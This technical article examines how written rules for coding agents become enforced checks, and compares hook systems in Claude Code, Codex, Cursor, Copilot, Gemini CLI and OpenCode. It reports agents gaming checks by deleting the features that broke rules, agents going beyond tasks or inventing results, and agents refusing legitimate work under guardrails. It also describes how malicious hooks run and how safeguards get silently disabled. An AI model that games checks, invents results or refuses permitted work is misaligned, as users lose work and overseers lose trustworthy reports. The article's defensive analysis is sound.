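    problems.append("End the subject line with a period.")
if not (verb.endswith("ed") or verb in IRREGULAR):
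    problems.append("Start with a past-tense verb, such as 'Added'.")
if problems:
    sys.exit("\n".join(problems))
```

If the agent tries to commit with the subject "Add truncation to Truncator", Git cancels the commit and the agent reads both error messages in the command's output. Git accepts the subject "Added truncation to Truncator."

Dang and colleagues compared their full check with a reader's judgement on 3,661 commits by agents, and the results matched on 99.6%. Most of the errors came from accepting "Fixed" in a ticket number as the verb, which the script above avoids by skipping the ticket number. The script still accepts "Speed up the loader." because "speed" ends in "-ed", but such an error hardly matters for a style rule.

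### How many rules become checks

Dang and colleagues took the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects through the same process. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 separate rules, of which 989 concerned something that an agent's run leaves evidence of. Of those 989, 166 were only recommendations. The remaining 823 all became programs, but just 294 of these decide their rule exactly. The other 529 look for a visible sign that usually accompanies compliance:

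| Written rule | What the check looks for | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imported code must have a compatible licence (matplotlib) | New files in the folder for outside code | Misses imported code in other folders |
| Deprecated functions must appear in the reference list (scikit-learn) | An edit to the list in the same change | Doesn't check that the right name was added |
| Write "astropy" for the software and "Astropy" for the project (astropy) | Either of the two spellings | Can't tell which meaning a sentence intends |

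The researchers then used the checks to grade four models, each in two harnesses, on 500 programming tasks. Agents that were told only where to find the documentation violated 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. Agents given all the rules in one local file still violated about a third.

Among the runs that solved their task, half of the violations occurred while the agent was working, for example when it committed code without first running the tests. A check that reads only the finished code would miss these violations, which is one reason to decide what evidence a check needs before writing it.

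### Letting a model write the checks

*ContextCov* (Reshabh Sharma, 2026; not the Sharma behind the package-version hook) automates the translation of written rules into checks. It reads an instruction file together with its headings, because a line such as "Use pytest" may appear under "Backend" and "Testing" and apply only there. A language model rewrites each line as a complete rule and sorts it into one of four groups: commands, patterns in the code, the structure of the project, and design principles that need judgement.

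For rules about commands, code and structure, ContextCov has a model write Python checks that later run without a model. Command checks run before the command does. Checks on code and structure can examine the whole project or only the latest changes. For design principles, a model compares the code with the rule, and ContextCov warns instead of blocking.

In one of Sharma's examples, the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command `npm run compile`. When an agent tries to run it, ContextCov blocks it, quotes the rule and tells the agent to look at the output of the editor's build task.

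In an early version of the paper, the system produced 46,316 checks for 723 popular repositories, about 64 per repository. Of the 34,374 checks written as code, all but one were valid Python. About 24% of all checks found at least one violation, and together they reported more than 500,000 violations across 81% of the repositories. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because valid Python can enforce the wrong rule and some of the reported violations were surely false alarms. No agents took part, so the violations were in code the projects already had.

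The current version tests accuracy directly, with 788 checks for 12 repositories. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 82.8% of a sample of 384 reported violations to be real, and Sharma compared its judgements with a person's on the same sample. On 300 programming tasks, compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov. Sharma also tried giving the agent the instructions as text and having a model review its own compliance. The better of these two methods reached 67.0% and the other 50.3%. However, a language model wrote the instruction files for projects that had none, so some of the rules did not come from maintainers.

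In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from corrections that users had given agents in real coding sessions. They tested six models on 19 tasks with 29 preferences to follow. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences without any rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% with the same rules in a structured form that a checker applied during the work. The test is small and the researchers picked its tasks by hand, but its results agree with ContextCov's finding that agents follow rules better when the rules are checked as well as stated.

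TellOnce turns a correction into code only when it is a simple rule without exceptions, and has a model judge rules that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but no reliable check exists, the agent receives it only as guidance. A rule whose meaning is unclear stays switched off.

### A check that looks things up

"Use the latest version of every package" is hard to enforce with a fixed pattern because the latest versions change from week to week. YUL, the package-version hook tested by Sharma and colleagues, looks up the latest versions in the public registries. It checks direct edits to a project's package list and install commands that change the list. The hook blocks an exact version older than the latest, a range that excludes the latest, and a package that doesn't exist. Blocking nonexistent packages matters because a model can generate a plausible but fake package name, which an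 attacker could then register and use to publish harmful code.

The need for the hook varied greatly with the kind of package:

| Kind of package | Outdated without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 | Outdated without the hook, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (steps in automated workflows) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
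| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up the newest release, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory. For JavaScript and Python, they mostly used install commands, which do look up the newest release. Where such a command exists, making the agent use it may be simpler than writing a hook.

Five runs with the hook stayed on an outdated version. In two of them, DeepSeek treated the hook's message as untrustworthy. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, it treated the text as possibly planted, partly because the suggested releases were newer than its training data. OpenCode had passed the message on as an ordinary tool error. Claude Code labels such text as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat it as the user's, and Opus did not treat it as possibly planted. The fifth step of the translation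 therefore depends on the harness as well as the wording.

In two other runs, the package was listed in a part of the file that the hook doesn't read. These misses contradict Sharma and colleagues' claim that their design guarantees up-to-date packages. In the last run, the agent had deliberately chosen an older version for compatibility. Some projects need older versions, for instance because they must run on an old version of Java, but the rule "always use the latest" has no exception for them.

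The latest version is only a proxy for a secure one. It fixes known security holes, but a new release may also contain faults that nobody has found yet.

### Linters, type checkers and contracts

Developers had tools for enforcing written conventions long before coding agents existed. A linter scans source code for forbidden patterns. A type checker confirms that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects, and a runtime contract stops the program when a value breaks a stated condition. If a score must lie between 0 and 1, a contract can reject 1.3 without relying on the agent to follow the rule.

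Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, proposes moving as many conventions as possible out of long instruction files and into tools that check them automatically. Rules that the tools can't express would stay in comments next to the code they govern.

Winninger's experiment tested whether this makes code easier to review. It used an ordinary and a constrained version of a program of about 500 lines, each containing the same 11 hidden backdoors. A small model, Gemma 4, reviewed both versions one function at a time. It found 6 backdoors in the ordinary version and 9 in the constrained one. With a tool that looked up related parts of the code, it found 9 in the ordinary version and 10 in the constrained one. The model raised some false alarms on the constrained version but none on the ordinary one.

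Winninger calls the result preliminary. With an earlier review prompt and eight backdoors, the model found five in the ordinary version without the lookup tool and only four in the constrained version with it. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether linters make agents follow rules, because the backdoors were designed to pass the enforced checks. Without the lookup tool, the model found three more backdoors in the constrained version than in the ordinary one, and all three broke rules written in plain language beside the code. This supports keeping written rules close to the code more than it supports replacing them with automatic checks.

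Ready-made tools also lack checks for a particular project's own rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects, most of them violations of the project's own rules, in proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Together, nine free analysis tools with standard settings found 8 of the defects. To catch the rest, a team would have to add its own rules to the tools, which again means translating written rules into checks.

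### Guardrails that remain advice

Some systems that look like automatic checks are still instructions. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) condenses 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 guardrails. Each has up to five parts: when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work involved. For example, one guardrail forbids the agent from changing a failing test instead of repairing the code, unless the user asked for the test to be corrected. It tells the agent to fix the code and run the test again.

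AgentGuard loads the relevant guardrails into the model's context before the agent acts. These guardrails are advisory, like a rules file, because they don't change the agent's permissions or intercept its tool calls.

Dai and Wang tested them on 100 other tasks, each with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing command. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every task three times with the guardrails and three times without:

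| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did something abnormal, such as going beyond the task or inventing a result | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| The agent handled the planted problem correctly and finished all the legitimate work | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |

The advice made a large difference, but the agent still misbehaved in more than a quarter of runs. The reviewers could see which runs had guardrails, and all the runs used the same repository. Dai and Wang didn't compare AgentGuard with other instructions urging caution, so it is unclear how much the recorded failures contributed.

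The five-part format would make a good specification for an enforced check, because it requires the author to think about exceptions. A written exception for compatibility would let YUL accept an older version chosen deliberately.

### When the translation is wrong

A model can use common sense to interpret a vague sentence in a rules file, but a check built from a misreading gives the same wrong answer every time. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, though the rule's author may have meant only one folder. Reshabh Sharma defends the strict reading, arguing that developers can correct a false block, while missed violations accumulate unnoticed.

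That argument is sound when a person sees the block, but an agent working alone is more likely to obey the block. At ContextCov's measured accuracy, an agent that acted on 60 reported violations would change correct code about ten times.

Models can also fill gaps in a project's rules with conventions common in other projects. Most projects use the imperative for commit messages, such as "Add truncation", so a check based on that convention would enforce the opposite of Django's rule. Django also requires a ticket number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

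Rules that need judgement are the hardest to translate. In the early version of ContextCov, they made up about a quarter of all checks. One VS Code rule tells developers to define a proper interface instead of using another component's stored data. A program could search for certain names, but deciding what belongs to which component requires understanding the design. For rules like this, a warning that a person reads is better than a block based on a crude test such as a name search.

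### Passing the check without doing the work

Even an accurate check can lead an agent to the wrong repair. Wynter gave agents 25 proposed changes that broke project rules, and a commercial checker told them where the violations were. Wynter's own company sells the checker. Each model made 125 attempts under each condition. In many of them, the agent got rid of the violation by deleting the new feature that contained it:

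| Model | Feature removed, no checker | Feature removed, checker only | Feature removed, checker that also reports deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A score that measured only whether the violation was gone would have counted all of these deletions as successes. Agents also deleted features when they reviewed their own work without a checker, so the checker did not create the habit. Reporting deletions nearly ended it. With that report, the share of attempts that fixed the violation, compiled and kept the feature was 69% for Haiku, 90% for Sonnet and 93% for Fable, compared with 26%, 46% and 45% without the checker.

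The extra check covered only missing or emptied files. Across all the experiments, 21 Python repairs kept the file but deleted the validation code that broke the rule, which also removed the behaviour the change was meant to add.

An agent may also treat a checker's findings as a complete list. One change broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker.

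Some developers already expect this sort of shortcut. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, reports that 4.9% of files with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass. A team that requires passing tests could add a second check that flags any change to an existing test for human review.

### Who reviews the checks

When a model writes the checks, any rule it misreads will be enforced wrongly unless someone catches the mistake. Dang and colleagues had the model test each check on invented cases, normally one that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. These tests catch programming errors, but if the model misunderstands the rule, the same mistake may appear in both the check and the cases. Two people with professional programming experience therefore reviewed 150 of the 823 checks and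 accepted 87.2%. If the rest are similar, reviewers would reject about 105 of the 823.

TellOnce uses a second model call to review each check. This call labels the example cases without seeing the expected answers, and the system activates the check only if all the labels and results agree. This requires no human review, but two calls to a language model can make the same mistake.

ContextCov stores its checks in a file that developers can read, edit or switch off before use. The best reviewer is probably whoever wrote the rule, since only that person knows what it was meant to cover. They can review a check without reading Python. For the commit rule, a list of ten subject lines marked "accepted" or "blocked" would show if the check enforces the wrong tense. A team can also set a new check to only warn for a week, then read what it would have blocked before turning on blocking.

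Reshabh Sharma suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to a badly worded rule. A person should approve any change, because loosening the rule may be the quickest way for the agent to finish its task.

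## What vendors provide, and whose settings prevail

A hook written for one coding agent may not protect a developer who switches to another. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenCode can all run a user's own code before a tool call and block the call. They differ in which calls that code can catch and what happens when that code fails. An administrator's settings, and sometimes a project's, can also determine whether a user's hooks run.

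### Six tools compared

The table shows the default behaviour of hooks that run before a tool call.

| Tool | Calls a hook can block | If the hook's script crashes | Compatibility with Claude Code hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nearly all | Call continues | Native format |
| Codex CLI (spring 2026) | Simple shell commands, file patches, MCP tools | Call continues | Accepts the same JSON denial |
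| Cursor | All | Call continues | Can load Claude Code hooks |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | All | Blocks | Reads hooks in a project's Claude Code settings |
| Gemini CLI | All | Call continues, with a warning | Own format |
| OpenCode (version 1 plugins) | All | Probably blocks | None, since hooks are plugin code |

The Codex entry on crashes comes from Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks* (April 2026). For OpenCode, the blog ai-suka (2026) explains that a plugin blocks a call by throwing an error, so an accidental error in the same code would probably block the call too. OpenCode has since changed its plugin format and published a migration guide, so anyone with an old safeguard should test it again after upgrading.

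Claims that Codex or Cursor has no blocking hooks are out of date. Codex's first hooks, in March 2026, could not block a command, but later versions can. Some Cursor users have asked for a hook that stops shell commands, and Cursor now documents one called `beforeShellExecution`. Claims about whether hooks catch particular actions are harder to settle. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* repeats a report that Codex hooks did not run reliably for file patches, while OpenAI lists patches among the calls a hook can intercept. Both could be right if a bug affected some versions. A user can test this by asking Codex to patch a disposable file that the hook should protect.

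Copilot is the strictest of the six about broken scripts. According to GitHub, a script that crashes or exits with any code other than 0 blocks the call, even if it has printed an approval. But if the script times out, by default after 30 seconds, the call continues through the normal permission checks. GitHub applies this even to hooks installed by an administrator, so that a slow hook can't silently stop people's work. A hook that queries a web address also lets the call continue when the server doesn't answer. In Copilot, a release check that reads a local file is therefore safer than one that waits for a company server.

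Cursor has a `failClosed` option, similar to Claude Code's `onFailure`, that covers crashes, timeouts and malformed output. It has no effect if Cursor never starts the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the August 2026 command-line version on Windows ignored hooks in the personal settings folder. The user had set the hooks to fail closed, but the agent still read files that the hooks should have protected.

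Google's descriptions of hooks in Gemini CLI don't quite agree. *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* says that a user's custom logic is "always respected" because the harness waits for the hook to finish. But according to *Gemini CLI hooks*, if a single line of stray text precedes the hook's JSON answer, the harness ignores the answer and allows the action, even though it waited for the hook.

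Other tools can do some things that Claude Code can't. A Claude Code hook can't remove personal data from a request before the model reads it, but Gemini CLI has an event that lets a hook change the prompt first. Copilot has a similar event that lets a hook rewrite the version of the request the model receives.

Hooks can also stop working when the same tool runs in the cloud. Cursor's cloud agents run a project's hooks but not those in the user's personal folder, and they skip hooks that call a language model or guard MCP tools. They sometimes begin with exploratory turns in a read-only environment, where no hooks run. *Project-level hooks and root-level hooks no longer work in Cloud Agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, includes a reply confirming a bug that made cloud agents ignore project hooks as well. Copilot's cloud agent loads hooks only from the repository. It also approves all tool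 calls in advance, so users have to put safeguards in the hook that runs before each tool call, not the one for permission requests.

Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Google is replacing Gemini CLI for individual users with Antigravity CLI, which keeps hooks but lacks some other features. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that companies with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions keep their access to Gemini CLI.

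### Moving a hook to another tool

The handbook *Agentic Software Engineering* gives versions of a hook against `rm -rf` for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The check is identical in all three, but the field names and the format of the hook's answer differ. Adapters can handle some of these differences. For example, pivanov's *Cursor Adapter* translates Cursor's separate events for shell commands, outside tools and file reads into one general event.

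An adapter can't add behaviour that a tool lacks. Suppose the developer with the JavaScript package has a release hook that returns `ask` when it finds no approval on record. Claude Code prompts the developer. Codex, in the May 2026 version, reports an error and lets the call continue. Cursor's hook for all tools accepts `ask` but does not enforce it, though its hook for shell commands supports it. Copilot's command-line version prompts the user if one is present, and refuses the call in autopilot mode and in the cloud. If the hook has to work in every tool, `deny` is safer, with a message telling the agent to wait for the developer.

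Small differences in how agents interpret matchers can also disable a hook without any error. In Claude Code, the matcher `^Notebook` covers every tool whose name starts with "Notebook". Copilot can read the same settings file, but it requires a pattern to match the whole name, so `^Notebook` would match only a tool named "Notebook".

The developer serpro69 ran into a larger gap when adapting a Claude Code plugin for Codex. In Claude Code, hooks enforced a deny-list of files on every tool, including the file-reading tool, but Codex hooks couldn't intercept file reads or web searches. *ADR 0005* records serpro69's decision to release the Codex version despite the gap. One hook would check shell commands, and another would add the deny-list to the prompt at the start of each session as instructions for the model.

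serpro69 considered wrapping Codex's file-reading tool in a custom one with its own check, but rejected this as too much added complexity for a gap that OpenAI would close. Waiting for OpenAI would have denied users the rest of the plugin in the meantime. The record also calls for telling users plainly that Codex gives them weaker protection than Claude Code.

The decision is reasonable for a preference about which tool to use, but less so for protecting a file of passwords. serpro69 expected models to follow the written instructions in most cases, but Huang and colleagues found frequent lapses. serpro69 also acknowledges that text planted in material the agent reads could override the instructions. Keeping the passwords out of any folder the agent can read would be safer.

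On April 26, 2026, serpro69 updated the record because Codex hooks could now intercept file patches and MCP tools, though still not file reads or web searches. The plugin's users would get the extra protection only after someone added the new tools to its hooks.

### When personal, project and company hooks meet

Most of these tools combine hooks from different places. Suppose three hooks apply when Ana uses Claude Code at work. Her company's hook logs every command, the project's hook checks releases, and one she wrote herself stops the agent from discarding unsaved notes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code merges hooks from all levels, so by default all three run, and any one of them can block a call.

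Two settings change this. Ana can turn off hooks with `disableAllHooks`, and the company's administrator can set `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which restricts Claude Code to hooks from the managed settings:

| Hook | Default | Ana turns hooks off | Administrator allows only managed hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: log every command | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Project: check releases | Runs | Off | Off |
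| Ana: protect unsaved notes | Runs | Off | Off |

The administrator's setting protects the company by preventing anyone from switching off the log and by stopping hooks hidden in downloaded projects from running on employees' machines. But it also turns off Ana's own safeguards. If nobody tells her, she may rely on a hook that no longer runs.

The company can avoid this by moving useful hooks into the managed settings or into a plugin that it enables for everyone, since Anthropic exempts such plugins from the restriction. Ana can back up some of her hooks with deny rules, because Anthropic doesn't list permission rules among the things this setting disables. A deny rule can block the Git command that discards changes, but it can't check for unsaved notes first.

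Codex has an equivalent setting, and an administrator can also force hooks on or off for everyone. Daniel Vaughan's *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the order of precedence when a company has several sets of requirements. Those from the cloud come first, then those the company pushes to its Macs, then those in a file on the machine. Codex distributes the settings but not the scripts they call, so the company has to install and update those separately. A hook can't do its check on a laptop that lacks the script.

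Cursor runs all matching hooks and, if their answers conflict, follows the one from the highest-priority source, in the order enterprise, team, project, user. Read literally, this means a project's hook could approve an action that Ana's own hook had refused, whereas Claude Code would still block it. Gemini CLI ranks a project's settings above the user's, and the user's above those for the whole machine.

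Copilot gives a project even more influence over personal hooks. If the repository's main settings file sets `disableAllHooks`, Copilot's command-line version runs only the administrator's hooks in that repository and skips all others, including those from the user's own folder. That file can be part of the shared repository, so a project could turn off safeguards that its contributors wrote for themselves. Anyone who depends on a personal hook should check for this setting before working in an unfamiliar project.

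That setting doesn't affect GitHub's policy hooks, which administrators install for a whole machine. However, these hooks don't run in Copilot's cloud agent, so a company that wants the same check there also has to add it to each repository. Cursor does run an enterprise's managed hooks in the cloud.

### Trusting other people's hooks

If the developer commits the release hook, every colleague who downloads the project also gets a script that the harness may run with their permissions. Some hooks run as soon as a session starts, so a malicious script could read private files or send data elsewhere before the colleague asks the agent for anything.

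Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran every time someone reopened an affected project.

Claude Code asks the user whether to trust the folder as a whole and has no separate review of each hook. The user therefore has to read the hooks before trusting the project and again after downloading changes. Cursor also runs a project's hooks once the user has trusted the workspace.

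Codex adds a second decision, a review of each hook. It detects changed hooks by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text of each hook's definition. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex began doing this in version 0.129.0 and added a full review screen at startup in version 0.131.0.

Codex's hook review covers only the command that starts a script. If a user approves `python3 .codex/hooks/check_release.py` and a colleague later edits `check_release.py`, the hook's definition and hash stay the same, and Codex runs the new script without asking for approval again. The user still has to check changes to every file the hook calls. Gemini CLI similarly treats a project hook as new, and warns about it, when its name or command changes.

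The extra review can also leave a good hook switched off. Mercer, in *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running?*, describes a project whose hook Codex silently skipped because the user had trusted the project but not approved the hook. Codex has an option to bypass the review, which OpenAI intends for automated jobs that check their hooks some other way. Mercer advises against leaving it on as a fix, since the next changed hook would run without review.

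Copilot limits the damage a bad hook can do instead of relying only on the user's judgement. When the user turns on its sandbox, hooks from the repository, plugins and personal settings run under the same limits as the agent's commands, unlike in Claude Code. However, the sandbox may stop a hook from reading a file it needs, and if the hook then crashes before a tool call, Copilot blocks the call.

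OpenCode automatically loads plugins from a project's plugin folder. Besides checking tool calls, a plugin can answer pending permission requests and replace the permission rules for a session. OpenCode evaluates those session rules after the agent's own and applies the last rule that matches, so a plugin can loosen a user's restrictions as well as tighten them.

Reviewing hooks is not enough to make an unfamiliar project safe. Datadog Security Labs tested Codex and Claude Code and found other project settings that could start a program before the user's first request, without an approval prompt. They advise treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script. For a stranger's project, that means opening it in a disposable environment with no valuable passwords. Google's *Hooks on Gemini CLI* recommends reading third-party scripts before enabling them and suggests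 running untrusted ones in a container.

### Reviewers supplied by the vendor

Codex's auto-review is the counterpart to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It was new in version 0.124, according to Daniel Vaughan. It has a narrower job than the classifier, judging only requests to act outside the sandbox, such as reaching a blocked network address. Codex sends the planned action and the recent conversation to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if it judges that the user has sufficiently authorised them.

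In both tools, a user's hook can refuse a call whatever the reviewer would have decided. If the classifier refuses a call, Claude Code triggers a `PermissionDenied` event. A hook on this event can record the refusal or tell the model it may try again, but that doesn't approve the next attempt.

Codex can run a hook just before it asks for approval. In the npm release example, publishing needs approval if the sandbox blocks the network, and the developer's hook can refuse the request when no release is on record. If the hook makes no decision, the request goes through the normal approval process, which presumably means the automatic reviewer if the developer has turned it on. The hook doesn't run for commands that need no approval, so if the sandbox allows access to the package registry, the developer also needs a hook that runs before the tool call.

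Copilot is stricter here. A hook can approve many permission requests for the user, but only the user can approve a request to leave the sandbox. A hook can still refuse such a request.

Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. OpenAI's description of how its staff use auto-review gives no error rate. An error rate for Codex would not be directly comparable, because its reviewer receives only the requests that cross the sandbox's boundary.

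A hook and a reviewer together can catch more than either alone. If a hook misses 5% of dangerous commands and a classifier misses 11%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss

*0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0055*,

or about one in 180. The real figure is probably higher, because an unusual command that the hook's author didn't foresee may also be harder for the classifier to judge. The two also make different kinds of mistake. The release hook knows whether the developer recorded an approval but recognises only certain commands. The classifier can recognise a release in an unfamiliar form, but it might take "get the new version ready" as permission to publish.

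### What is still missing

Vendors have put much of their effort into adding hook events. Claude Code has 33, Cursor 21, Copilot 14 and Gemini CLI 11, while Codex had ten in May. Many of the extra events are useful for logging or for adding information to the prompt. To stop a dangerous action, most users need only the event that fires before a tool call, and the settings that make a broken hook block the action matter more than additional events.

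None of this shows users which of their written rules the software enforces. Claude Code can list the hooks it has loaded, and its `InstructionsLoaded` event fires when a rules file enters the prompt. But neither feature links a rule such as "never publish without approval" to the hook that enforces it, or warns that no such hook exists. Yan's criticism of CLAUDE.md as a "write-only channel" therefore still applies to users who have set up hooks.

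Users can supply part of the missing connection themselves. A team could write each hook's name next to the corresponding rule in CLAUDE.md and keep a short list of calls the hook should block. Testing those calls in every tool the team uses, locally and in the cloud, would reveal an unsupported answer or a mismatched pattern before the agent attempts a real release.
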